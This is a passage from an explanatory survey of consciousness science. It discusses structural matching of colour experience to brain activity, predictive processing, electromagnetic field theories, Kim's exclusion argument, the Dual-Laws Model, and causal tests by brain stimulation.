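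The other weakness is that participants could see all the colours, so the experiment does not show whether V4 would keep the loop for colours a person fails to see. If it would, the loop would reflect colour processing whether or not that processing is conscious. Distinguishing conscious from unconscious processing still requires comparing seen and unseen stimuli, and *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* recommends structural matching only as a complement to that comparison.

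*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that people's judgements of object similarity matched magnetic recordings of brain activity. The match began 80 to 100 milliseconds after the object appeared, and in every participant it lasted at least half a second. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, distances between neural states often track similarity judgements in other senses too.

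In another study, Rosenthal and colleagues recorded the magnetic responses of 18 people to four hues, each in a light and a dark version. The data are available in NEI Data Commons' *Decoding Color with Magnetoencephalography (MEG)*. *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity* reports that the brain's representation of a hue depended on whether it was light or dark, in a way that fits how people name colours. English speakers call both light and dark blue "blue" but call dark orange "brown". A ring of hues therefore leaves out part of the structure.

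### Swapping red and green

Even a perfect match may not show which brain pattern goes with which experience. If red, yellow, green and blue sit in that order at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are √2 (about 1.41) apart and opposites are 2 apart.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Yellow | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
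| Blue | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

If red and green swap places, red is still 1.41 from yellow and from blue, and still 2 from green, so every number in the table stays the same.

Suppose a researcher has recorded four brain patterns with exactly these distances and wants to match them to the four hues. Of the 24 possible matchings, 16 fail because they make the wrong hues opposites, such as red and yellow. The other eight fit perfectly, so the distances can't determine which one is correct. Brouwer and Heeger's eight evenly spaced colours have the same problem, since 16 arrangements of an evenly spaced ring of eight preserve every distance.

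Experimenters usually know which colour they showed, so in practice they can label each pattern. But that label identifies the light that entered the eye, and the philosophical puzzle is about what the person experienced. Imagine someone who has the experience other people call green when looking at a tomato, and the one they call red when looking at grass. This person would still have learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else, and if colour experience were as regular as the circle, all their similarity judgements would be normal too.

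An automorphism is a rearrangement of a space that leaves all its relations unchanged. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) argues that the structuralist's first assumption holds only if the space has no automorphism except the trivial one, which leaves every point where it is. Most of the spaces that scientists use have other automorphisms, so the assumption fails for them.

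Structuralists reply that real colour space is lopsided. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, notes that people can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and that red can be more saturated than yellow. In the example, if red moves out to a distance of 1.3 from the centre, yellow is 1.64 from red but still 1.41 from green, so anyone who swapped red and green would give unusual similarity judgements. Swapping yellow and blue would still leave all the distances unchanged, so one irregularity is not enough. If yellow also moves in to 0.8, all six distances between the hues differ, and only one of the 24 ways of matching patterns to hues fits.

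This is a good reply to the swap because it turns a puzzle that seemed impossible to test into a question about the shape of colour space. Kleiner agrees that inversion arguments are much weaker if that space has few symmetries. But the irregularities in the neural map would have to be large enough to distinguish from measurement noise. Researchers would also need to know the correct shape of the space of colour experience, and different ways of measuring similarity give somewhat different shapes.

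Lyre adds that colours are tied to other experiences. Dark objects get hotter in the sun than light ones, so a person whose colours were inverted would notice a mismatch between what they saw and what they felt. This is a reason to think people would notice a swap of light and dark, but it gives little reason to think they would notice a swap of red and green.

A remaining, more radical doubt is that someone might have a colour space with exactly the normal lopsided shape but unfamiliar qualities at every point. Lyre concedes that he cannot rule out this bare possibility, and that if it is the core of the hard problem, structure cannot solve it. A structuralist can reply that a colour experience is nothing more than its place among the others, so the description does not pick out a real difference. But this reply relies on the first assumption, which the match between maps does not support,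 since someone who believes in unfamiliar qualities would predict the same match.

### Whether a match explains anything

Kleiner favours describing experience with mathematical structures. He thinks theories of consciousness have multiplied because most theorists only have to sort brain states into conscious and unconscious. A theorist who had to derive the whole shape of colour space would face far more constraints. But he sees no good reason to assume that the brain's structure must mirror that shape.

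His main objection is that a match does not explain why the map of experience has its shape. A researcher needs both maps before establishing a match, which then shows only which points on them correspond. It does not show what shape the map of experience would have if the brain were different, and most accounts of scientific explanation require this kind of "what if" information.

Kleiner also draws an analogy with video games, where the code determines everything the player sees but nothing in it is laid out like the scene on the screen. Brain processes might likewise determine what colours look like without resembling the structure of colour experience. If so, the filter that Fink and colleagues propose could exclude the processes that determine the experience.

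The objection is right about mechanism but a little too strong about prediction. If a new colour produces a V4 pattern between those for red and orange, a structuralist can predict that the person will judge it to lie between red and orange. Chalmers had made the same point about stripes, where a systematic match lets researchers extend a correlation to untested cases. Fink and colleagues also predict that people with red–green colour blindness experience every colour differently from other people, rather than just confusing two of them, because removing one set of differences changes the whole space. However, the match does not explain how V4 comes to arrange colours in a loop.

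Resemblance is also easy to find. Lyre gives the example of a neural map that happens to have the same layout as a crater on the moon. The map would not represent the crater, because the crater did not help to produce it and the person makes no use of the resemblance. Lyre therefore requires that a neural structure have the right causal history and that the brain be able to exploit it. These conditions exclude accidental matches, but they also mean that structure alone is not enough for representation.

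### Prediction, error and precision

Seth and others have looked for the missing mechanism in predictive processing, a general theory of how the brain works. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and uses the mismatch, called prediction error, to correct itself. Its picture of the world therefore doesn't come from those signals alone. *Consciousness science* (2025), a review that Seth co-wrote, describes perception on this view as the brain's "best guess" about the causes of its sensory signals.

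An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Someone looks at a faded banana. On a scale from 0 (grey) to 10 (vivid yellow), the brain predicts 8, because bananas are usually yellow, but the signal from the eyes indicates 4. The error is 4 − 8 = −4. The brain then revises its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + weight × error

The weight is the precision of the sensory signal divided by the sum of the precisions of the signal and the prediction. Precision measures how reliable a signal is and equals 1 divided by its variance. In daylight the sensory signal might have a precision of 3 and the prediction a precision of 1. The weight is then 3/4 and the new estimate is 8 − 3 = 5. In dim light the two precisions might be reversed, which makes the weight 1/4 and the estimate 7.

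Seth holds that a person experiences the content of the corrected prediction, not the incoming signal. The same signal should therefore look yellower in dim light. Prediction errors keep the experience tied to the world, and precision determines how much expectation and the senses each influence it. Many theorists also treat attention as an increase in the weight given to particular errors. Lyre thinks this theory fits naturally with structuralism, because an error signal encodes a difference and structuralists think that experience consists of differences.

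Active inference extends the theory to action. The brain can reduce an error by changing its prediction or by changing the signal, for example by turning the head to get a better view. Similarly, if the brain predicts a normal temperature and signals from the body indicate cold, it can trigger shivering to make the prediction come true. Seth uses this to explain why emotions feel so different from seen objects. The brain makes predictions about a cup to find out what is there, so the cup appears to have a shape and a location. It makes predictions about the body mainly to regulate it, so the resulting experience is of things going well or badly, with no shape or location.

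This explanation connects a difference in how two experiences feel to a difference in what two brain processes do, which the other theories mostly fail to do. The connection is plausible, but nobody has shown that a process of regulation has to feel like anything, or that an experience without shape could not come from some other process.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is uneven. *Consciousness science* reports substantial evidence that signals from higher to lower brain areas contribute to conscious perception, and abundant evidence that expectations shape what people perceive. The evidence for the sensory prediction errors the theory requires is mixed, and weaker than the evidence for reward prediction errors, which dopamine neurons signal. The review also accepts that the theory does not specify what separates conscious from unconscious processing. The brain presumably makes and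 corrects many predictions that nobody experiences, including many involved in regulating the body. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) outlines the hypotheses behind INTREPID's test of active inference against integrated information theory.

### A model of how long a video seems

Computational neurophenomenology combines models like these with careful descriptions of experience. In the 1990s, the biologist Francisco Varela gave the name neurophenomenology to research that uses people's descriptions of their experience to guide the study of their brains. In the computational version, researchers choose a feature of experience that people can report, build a model in which some quantity should correspond to it, estimate that quantity from brain activity, and check whether it tracks the reports.

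A 2022 experiment by Sherman, Fountas, Seth and Roseboom applied much the same logic to the feeling of time passing. Participants in a scanner watched silent videos of up to 24 seconds and estimated how long each had lasted. A model with no clock compared successive patterns of activity in a brain region and counted a "salient event" each time the change exceeded a threshold. The more events it counted, the longer the video should have seemed.

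Longer videos leave room for more events, so the researchers could reconstruct a video's true duration from the event count in any brain region they tried. The count in the visual cortex also predicted how far people's estimates were too long or too short, but the counts in the auditory cortex and the region that handles touch did not. The visual cortex count is therefore related to how long the video seemed, not only to how long it was.

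The model also makes the link understandable, since we would expect a stretch of time in which more happens to seem longer. Whether the result supports predictive processing is less clear. A large change is a reasonable stand-in for prediction error if the brain expects things to stay as they are, but a brain that merely registered change would give the same count. The participants also judged each video's length after it had ended, so the events may have shaped their memory of its length rather than their experience while watching. The researchers did not alter activity in the visual cortex to test whether this would change how time seemed to pass.

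### Meeting two demands out of three

The first requirement of a linking hypothesis is to name the brain variable, and the approach meets it fairly well. Structuralists name the distances between activity patterns, and Sherman and colleagues named a count of changes in one region. The main uncertainty is whether a scanner, which pools activity from very many neurons at each point, measures the distances that matter to the brain.

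It does better on the second demand, to say which experience would change and how, than any theory discussed so far except integrated information theory's account of felt space. If an experimenter shifted V4's response to red towards its response to orange, red should start to look more orange. Seth's aim of controlling the properties of experience commits him to trying such interventions. So far the evidence comes mainly from recordings, which don't show whether V4's loop produces colour experience or only accompanies it.

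The third demand is to explain why the variable goes with this experience rather than another, or none. Structuralists can explain why a given pattern goes with orange rather than turquoise, provided that colour space is asymmetrical enough and that its shape is all there is to explain. They do not try to explain why the pattern goes with any experience at all. Lyre states that his theory concerns the specific content of conscious states, not what makes a state conscious, and Seth deliberately sets that question aside.

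Seth expects the question to seem less pressing as researchers explain more of the properties of experience. He may be right, but finding more matches would not be enough, because a thing can share the structure of an experience without having the experience. The marked intervals on the ruler, for example, overlap as places in felt space do, but the ruler does not feel space.

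## Theories in which experience acts back on the brain

The structure of colour experience could match the structure of activity in V4 even if the experience had no effect on the brain. Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain activity produces experience but experience has no effects. The nineteenth-century biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which runs on the engine's steam but does not help to drive the engine. Few scientists defend the view openly, but a theory can imply it. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness*, argue that the usual view in neuroscience does, because if computation by connected neurons accounts for everything the nervous system does, experience plays no causal role.

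Some researchers have given experience a causal role in their models. Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist, identifies experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, which can change how neurons fire. Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, engineers at the University of Tokyo, propose that a higher level of organisation in the brain controls the neurons that make it up.

### Reports that experience does not explain

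If epiphenomenalism is true, a person with a headache who says "My head hurts" would say the same words without the pain, provided their neurons did the same things, so the pain does not explain the words. Epiphenomenalism leaves out Graziano's Arrow B, which runs from experience back to neurons. Ukachoke (2026), in *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, requires that arrow. Ukachoke argues that people recognise, remember and describe their experiences, all of which takes neural processing, so an experience must be something that neurons can detect and process.

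An epiphenomenalist can reply that the same neurons cause both the hurt and the words that report it, so people who complain of headaches usually have them, just as a falling barometer usually means a storm. This reply is consistent, but people trust barometers because they have also seen the storms. If experience affects nothing, every statement and button press would be the same in a world without it, so no report could be evidence for epiphenomenalism or for a law connecting neurons to hurt.

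William James saw a further difficulty. Burns hurt, and food tastes good to a hungry person, which makes sense if pain and pleasure guide behaviour. If they had no effect, natural selection could not have favoured these feelings over the opposite ones.

Theories that identify the headache with the brain activity avoid these problems, because the headache then has whatever effects the activity has. Other theories have difficulty giving experience a causal role.

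### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known account of the difficulty in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. Applied to the headache, his account is roughly as follows.

1. The headache depends on a brain state, and cannot change unless the brain changes. Philosophers say that it "supervenes" on the brain state.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. This principle is the causal closure of the physical world.
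3. The headache is not the same thing as the brain state.
4. Events do not regularly have two separate causes that are each enough on their own, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart at the same instant. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.
5. The person's hand reaches for an aspirin. The brain state is enough to move the hand, so the headache does not move it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks a headache can make a hand move has to reject a premise. An identity theorist denies that the headache and the brain state are different things. Someone who rejects causal closure has to find a physical event in the brain that physical causes do not fully account for, and nobody has found one. McFadden's proposal is also an identity theory, although it identifies experience with something unusual. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue that causal closure is not a principle of physics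 at all.

### Experience as the brain's electromagnetic field

McFadden and the neurophysiologist Susan Pockett each proposed an electromagnetic field theory of consciousness around 2000. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) starts from the binding problem that occupied Crick and Koch. A logic gate that computes "A and B" gives a single output, which cannot preserve both inputs, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. Neurons combine their inputs in much the same way, so no single neuron holds the shape, colour and texture of a face at once. By contrast, the value of an electromagnetic field at any point reflects all the charges nearby.

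1. When a neuron fires, ions cross its membrane and create an electric field around it.
2. Fields from neurons that fire at different times largely cancel, while fields from neurons that fire together add up. If 10,000 neurons each contribute one unit, the total is about 100 units when their timing is random and 10,000 when they are in step.
3. The combined field carries information from all these neurons, and this information is the experience.
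4. The field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of other neurons, and those already close to firing may fire.
5. These neurons add to the field, which can recruit still more neurons, and some of the firing reaches the muscles as speech or movement.

McFadden uses this loop to explain several facts about consciousness. People can whistle while cycling but cannot read while holding a conversation, and he suggests this is because two conscious thoughts disturb each other, like ripples from two stones dropped in a pond. On his account, a beginner at the piano needs the field to nudge neurons towards the right notes, and practice strengthens the connections between the neurons until the skill no longer needs the field. During an epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in step, but he argues that the resulting field carries almost no information about the world, so the person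 loses consciousness.

The field's advantage over neurons is smaller than it seems. Its value at any one point is a sum, which preserves its inputs no better than a logic gate does, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 4 + 1. The details of a face would have to lie in how the field varies across the brain. McFadden would still have to explain why values at separate places belong to one experience, although he can fairly say that they belong to one continuous physical thing.

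Pockett identifies experiences with particular patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness*, she explains that the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex lie side by side, with their main branches pointing towards the surface, so their small fields add together when many of them receive signals at once. Stellate cells have branches pointing in all directions, so their fields largely cancel. Signals from the senses first pass mainly through stellate cells, whereas feedback from other cortical areas reaches the aligned branches of pyramidal cells. Her theory therefore predicts that seeing requires feedback, and she cites many experiments that support this. Lamme's theory and others make the same prediction without relying on fields.

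Pockett also relies on the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman's recordings of electrical activity in animals as they smelled odours. Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, report that odours such as banana and sawdust each had their own spatial pattern of activity, which changed when the animals learned to associate the odour with a reward. The patterns therefore depended on more than the chemicals in the air. But neurons generate the field, so any experience that correlates with a field pattern will also correlate with the neural activity that produces it. To favour the field over the neural activity, an experimenter has to show that the field itself makes a difference.

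### How strongly the field affects neurons

McFadden estimates that the field of a single firing neuron reaches only about 80 micrometres and so affects at most about 200 other neurons. The channels that make a neuron fire usually respond to voltage changes of tens of millivolts, but he cites evidence that changes of less than 1 millivolt can alter firing.

Such a small change could matter when a neuron's voltage is rising slowly towards the firing threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the voltage is rising at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond. A field that adds 0.5 millivolts makes the neuron fire 5 milliseconds earlier, which is a fifth of a cycle at 40 hertz. If strong input is raising the voltage at 5 millivolts per millisecond, the same field makes the neuron fire only 0.1 milliseconds earlier. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* adds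 that the effect also depends on the neuron's orientation in the field.

Experiments on slices of brain tissue have confirmed that electric fields like the brain's own can shift the timing of spikes. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou, Koch and colleagues exposed neurons in slices of rat cortex to weak electric fields. The fields changed the voltage across the neurons' membranes by less than half a millivolt, yet the timing of the spikes tended to follow the fields. The effect was strongest for fields that varied fewer than eight times a second, so it lends less support to a role for faster rhythms such as gamma. The experiment doesn't show that the field is what people feel, and a slice of cortex presumably has no experience.

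McFadden also cites transcranial magnetic stimulation, which is used to measure the perturbational complexity index, and says that the fields it induces are about as strong as the brain's own. But a standard pulse induces a field of roughly 100 volts per metre, tens of times stronger than the fields the cortex usually produces, so its effects are little evidence of what weak fields do.

He finds more relevant evidence in a study of monkeys that pulled a lever when a red dot seemed to vanish. In two early visual areas, the firing of individual neurons did not track what the monkeys reported seeing, but slower changes in the local electric field, at about 9 to 30 hertz, did. The result fits the theory, but it also fits the ordinary view that these changes reflect signals arriving from other areas and that the field is only a sign of those signals.

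### The implants of Lashley and Sperry

The classic objection to field theories is older than McFadden's and Pockett's versions. In the 1940s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler held that the shapes people see correspond to patterns of electric current in the cortex. Karl Lashley and his colleagues tested this in 1951 by placing strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of monkeys and pushing gold pins into it. Gold conducts electricity much better than brain tissue, so it should have distorted the currents, but the monkeys could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. In 1955 Roger Sperry and his colleagues put tantalum wires into the visual cortex of some cats and plates of mica, which blocks current, into that of others. The cats remained good at telling similar shapes apart.

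A field theorist can reply that the implants disturbed the field mainly near them, while neurons elsewhere kept generating it. The experiments also targeted steady currents flowing through the cortex, whereas McFadden's theory concerns rapidly changing fields that act on nearby neurons. The animals were also repeating discriminations they had practised. In McFadden's account a well-learned skill no longer needs the field, so his theory does not predict that the implants would ruin it.

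These replies support the claim that fields sometimes influence neurons more than the claim that the exact shape of the field determines what someone sees. If it does, metal and mica in the visual cortex should have altered how the shapes looked, and an animal that had learned to choose a triangle over a similar figure should have had at least some trouble recognising it. A stronger test would distort the field without damaging cells while an animal performs a task it has only just begun to learn, because McFadden says the field is necessary for such tasks.

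Pockett could make a further reply that McFadden cannot. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* describes experience in her theory as an epiphenomenon. If experience has no effects, the implants could have scrambled what the cats saw without changing what they did, so their good performance is no evidence against her theory, but no behaviour could be evidence for it either. Epiphenomenalism also fits badly with her claim that an experience is a field pattern, because if fields shift the timing of spikes, then the experience does affect the brain, if only slightly.

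Ukachoke objects to both versions. He accepts that fields influence neurons, but argues that a field acts diffusely on whole cells, and that neurons cannot extract a particular message from it or send the result to a chosen target. McFadden answers that the thousands of voltage-sensitive channels in each neuron are receivers. This shows that a neuron can respond to a field, but reporting an experience requires more. The field that goes with seeing green would have to push the neurons for speech towards saying "green", and the one for blue towards saying "blue". Ordinary connections between neurons can do this, but nobody has shown that fields do.

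### Equations with a direction

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, look to the way scientists describe systems for the missing causal role of experience, and need no special physical ingredient. They use Newton's law f = ma as an example. Someone who pushes a 10-kilogram cart with a force of 20 newtons gives it an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The equation also gives the force from the acceleration, but people change a cart's acceleration by pushing harder, and do not change the push by first altering the acceleration. Likewise, warming a room raises the reading on a thermometer, but moving the needle by hand does not warm the room.

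They record the direction of causation with a symbol borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writing a := f/m. The symbol ":=" means that a change on the right alters the left, but not the other way round. They call descriptions that use plain equations the Physical Stance and descriptions that mark cause and effect the Causal Stance. Replacing ":=" with "=" turns a causal description into a physical one, but no general method recovers the directions from the equations alone.

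This is the basis of their answer to Kim. They argue that physics may imply determinism, meaning that earlier physical states fix later ones, but that it does not define causes and so cannot imply that all causes are physical. Closure is an extra assumption, and within the Causal Stance a scientist may build a model in which mental causes affect physical states. They present this as a new version of the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that mental events cause physical events even though no strict laws govern the mental.

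The distinction is sound, but it mostly corrects Kim's wording and leaves his worry largely unanswered. He could drop the word "cause" and ask what difference the headache makes if the state of the brain already fixes whether the hand will move. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that it does, and say that the mental and the physical differ in how they are described, not in what exists. A mental cause is then like the setting on a thermostat, which affects the temperature of a room but is itself just the position of a dial. This is a reasonable way for both descriptions to be true, and it works because the mental cause is itself physical.

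### The Dual-Laws Model

In a directed equation b := F(a), researchers usually hold the rule F fixed and treat changes in a as causes. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, point out that changing F also changes b. If F doubles its input and a is 3, then b is 6. Raising a to 4 makes b 8, and so does keeping a at 3 and changing F to "add 5". They distinguish variable-level causes, which are changes in a, from structure-level causes, which are changes in F, and propose that the brain's higher level acts by changing F.

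*Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) applies this idea to the brain in its Dual-Laws Model. The lower level consists of neurons and synapses, and the higher level consists of whole networks of neurons, each treated as a function that turns inputs into outputs. The model works in a loop.

1. The higher level selects some of these functions and arranges them in an equation.
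2. The brain measures how far the functions are from satisfying the equation. The model writes this as err := e(d), where d is the input and e is the rule that the equation supplies.
3. Feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses inside the selected functions until the error is close to zero, much as a thermostat runs a heater until the room reaches the set temperature.
4. The higher level, which follows slower laws of its own, selects a new equation, and the adjustment starts again.

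A small example shows how this could work. Suppose one network computes f(x) = wx + 1, where w is the strength of a synapse, and another computes g(x) = 3x + 2. Suppose also that the selected equation is f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), which requires that the order of the two makes no difference. The left side is 3wx + 2w + 1 and the right side is 3wx + 5, so the error is 2w − 4. If w starts at 1, the error is −2, and feedback raises w until it reaches 2. If the higher level then selects a different equation, f(f(x)) = x, the only value of w that works is −1, so the same feedback now pushes w down without any new kind of input.

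Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, demonstrated this step in artificial networks that turned one picture of a coloured letter into another in two partial steps. Without feedback, the order of the steps affected the result, with a median error of 0.056. When training also penalised the difference between the two orders, the median error fell to 0.000176. This shows that such an equation can shape the connections inside the networks it describes. But the programmers chose the equation and kept it fixed, so the demonstration leaves out the higher level's own laws, which are the distinctive part of the model. In effect, the networks reduced an error they were trained to reduce, as artificial networks generally do. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi acknowledge that nobody has found the mechanism in a living brain.

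### Whether the model escapes Kim's argument

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that Kim's argument does not apply to their model because he considered a single higher-level state that depends entirely on its parts. Their higher-level cause is the choice and order of several functions, and the neurons inside those functions do not determine that choice. They also place the cause before its effect, since the brain first measures an error and then corrects it. They argue that this avoids overdetermination because the equation and the neurons contribute different things to the result.

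But something has to make the choice, and in the model it is another neural circuit, outside the selected functions. If one group of neurons selects an equation and another group adjusts to satisfy it, neurons are influencing other neurons, which Kim never denied. This looks like a whole influencing its parts only because the description assigns the selection to the higher level. Separating the rule from its input does not help either, because any change in F can equally be described as a change in a variable. For example, the rule "double or add 5" is a single function of two inputs, a and a switch.

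*Reconciling emergences* (2020) counts a whole as acting on its parts when the whole's state predicts something about their future that no individual part predicts. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi object that prediction is not causation, since an object's present position predicts its next one without causing it. They are right to require a mechanism as well as prediction, and they supply one.

### Where experience enters, and what would test the model

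In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) describe a model in which consciousness requires feedback from a higher level to a lower one. The contents of consciousness depend on which functions the higher level has selected, and they regard this selection as a form of attention. They do not identify experience with the feedback. They propose that experience, once it has arisen, influences which functions the higher level selects next, and so affects the neurons indirectly. They call the circuit that makes the selection the "I" because it both initiates actions and has the experiences.

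A direct test would change the selected equation in a living brain while keeping the sensory input the same, and check whether the synapses adjusted as the model predicts. Stopping the feedback should then end the experience. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi concede that such interventions are hard in real brains, so they recommend building both levels into simulations or robots and comparing the results with neural recordings. A robot could show that the mechanism produces flexible behaviour, but not that it is necessary for experience.

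The evidence for the model is thin. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi apply it to fast, intuitive thinking, in which neurons adjust to the current equation, and to slow, deliberate thinking, in which the higher level changes the equation. They note that a review of brain scans found no clear difference between the circuits behind the two. This fits a model in which both use the same networks, but it also fits many other accounts. The model also implies that consciousness is either on or off. Drowsiness seems to count against this, but Ohmura and Kuniyoshi suggest that rapid switching could look gradual. Testing this would require measurements fast enough to detect the switches.

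### Whether either mechanism should be felt

McFadden explains why a field should be felt by saying that hearing middle C is what a certain disturbance of the field feels like "from the inside", which assumes that the field has an inside. Fields also surround hearts, power lines and telephones, so he needs to explain why only some of them are conscious. He restricts consciousness to the part of the brain's field that influences the neurons controlling action and speech. This is close to the workspace theorists' criterion of global availability, with a field as the medium, and it leaves open the same question of why availability should feel like anything.

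Pockett thinks it is easier to accept that experience is identical to an invisible, constantly changing field than to neurons, which look nothing like experiences. But invisibility is a weak resemblance, since air is invisible too. Kitchener and Hales argue that neuroscientists should look to electromagnetism because nearly everything about a brain, from its atoms up, is electromagnetic. They accept that this is equally true of the pancreas, and that physics does not explain where a field's capacity for experience comes from. Jones and Hunt conclude that field theories may explain the unity of experience better than theories based on neurons, but do no better with the hard problem. Ukachoke doubts that they explain even unity better, because the brain's field remains continuous when consciousness breaks down.

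Giving experience a causal role doesn't favour identifying it with the field either. If experience is the field, it helps explain why people say their heads hurt. But if experience is the firing of neurons, it explains those words at least as well, by a route that neuroscientists already understand.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that their model does not directly explain subjective experience, and they remain agnostic about felt qualities considered in isolation. In their account of how consciousness influences the "I", the influence on the circuit comes from neural activity that correlates with experience. An epiphenomenalist could therefore accept every causal link in the model and add that the experience accompanies this activity without contributing to it. The headache itself could explain the words "My head hurts" only if it were identical to the neural activity, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi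 do not argue that it is.

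## Stimulating the brain to test for causes

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi want someone to change part of a living brain from outside and see whether experience changes with it. Such a test would help with every theory described so far, because most of the evidence for them comes from recordings. Havlík, Hlinka and colleagues (2023) recommend stimulation for this reason in *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation*. Researchers who study rivalry or masking change the picture rather than the brain state. Surgeons can change brain states directly through implanted electrodes, and since 2013 researchers have also done so by sending ultrasound through volunteers' skulls.

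### What an intervention would change

The philosopher James Woodward set out the account of causation behind such experiments in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention sets X so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. It must also affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. For example, moving a thermometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading.

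Suppose that the neurons in area N are active half the time, that a person has experience E half the time, and that the two agree 90% of the time. In 100 moments, both are present in 45, both are absent in 45, and each occurs alone in 5. At least three models produce exactly these numbers.

- N causes E. N switches on and off at random, and E matches it 90% of the time.
- A third factor, C, drives both. C switches on and off at random, N always matches it, and E matches it 90% of the time.
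- E drives N. E switches on and off at random, and N matches it 90% of the time.

Recording only N and E cannot distinguish these models, however long the recording. The experimenter therefore forces N on or off on randomly chosen trials.

| Model | E when N happens to be on | E when the experimenter forces N on | E when the experimenter forces N off |
|---|---|---|---|
| N causes E | 90% | 90% | 10% |
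| C drives both | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| E drives N | 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last two models, forcing N breaks its link with whatever normally sets it, and E is unaffected. The experimenter does not need many trials to see the difference. If E occurs in 18 of 20 trials with N forced on, N is almost certainly having an effect, because a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts.

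A result of 50% rules out the first model but does not distinguish between the other two. Forcing E on directly would distinguish them, because N would follow 90% of the time if E drives N and 50% of the time if C drives both. But nobody can change an experience without changing the stimulus or the brain, and either change might affect N by another route. This makes it much easier to test by intervention whether the brain affects experience than whether experience affects the brain.

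### Why a part passes the same test as a cause

In a fourth model, N is one part of E. Forcing N on completes the experience when the other parts are in place, which might be on 90% of trials. Forcing N off ends the experience unless other activity replaces N, which might happen on 10% of trials. These results are the same as if N caused E.

Elsewhere, people can tell whether one thing causes another or is part of it by changing the second thing and checking whether the first changes too. Smashing a light bulb does not move the switch that turned it on, but knocking down a house also knocks down its walls. To test N this way, an experimenter would have to change the experience and see whether N changed as a result, but nobody can change an experience directly.

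The neuroscientist Steven Miller has worked on this difficulty since 2001 and calls it the correlation/constitution distinction problem. In *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, Miller (2014) argues that scientists really want to identify the neural activity that makes up an experience, which may differ from the smallest set of activity sufficient for it. He illustrates this with Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower until it falls.

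The standing tower represents one experience, such as seeing the face during binocular rivalry, and each block is a kind of brain activity that closely tracks it. Some blocks are prerequisites for the experience, some make it up, and some are consequences of it, but the experimenter cannot see which are which. She suppresses them one at a time. If she removes five prerequisites and the tower stands, then removes a sixth and it falls, the sixth was necessary only because it supplied input to the blocks that make up the experience. If she instead removes five blocks that make up the experience, and the tower stands because others can replace them, she will wrongly conclude that they were never part of it. The minimal set can therefore include prerequisites and omit activity that is part of the experience.

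Stimulating a silent block doesn't settle the matter either, because it may work by activating another block further along.

Miller once thought that no combination of recording, suppression and stimulation would help, but he now thinks one would help in part. The experimenter would suppress every block that tracks the experience, leave alone the processes that keep the person awake, and then release and stimulate one block at a time. If the person reports the experience while all the other blocks are silent, the stimulated block cannot be working through them. Miller calls this the strongest evidence possible that the block is part of the experience. The method still could not find every part, because once the experience has appeared, adding a redundant part would change nothing, and neither would adding an irrelevant block. A brain in this state might also work so abnormally that activity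 that is never part of the experience in ordinary life becomes part of it.

Miller has in mind something like optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. In 2014 he judged that using it harmlessly in people was a very long way off. Even a perfect version would show only that no other correlate comes between the block and the experience. It would not settle Kriegel's question of whether the block causes the experience or is part of it.

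### Electrodes in sensory and prefrontal cortex

The most direct interventions on human experience take place in epilepsy wards, where surgeons implant electrodes to find the source of a patient's seizures. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Clinicians pass 50 pulses a second between two neighbouring contacts for 1 to 4 seconds, raising the current in steps but keeping it below the level that sets off abnormal discharges. The patient is awake and describes any effects.

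*Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* lists flashes of light, voices, warmth, tingling, pain, and feelings of falling or flying among the experiences patients report during brain stimulation. Some patients feel that the world is unreal or that they have left their bodies. When a surgeon makes someone see a flash in a dark room by passing current through their visual cortex, the activity there is clearly not just an after-effect of seeing.

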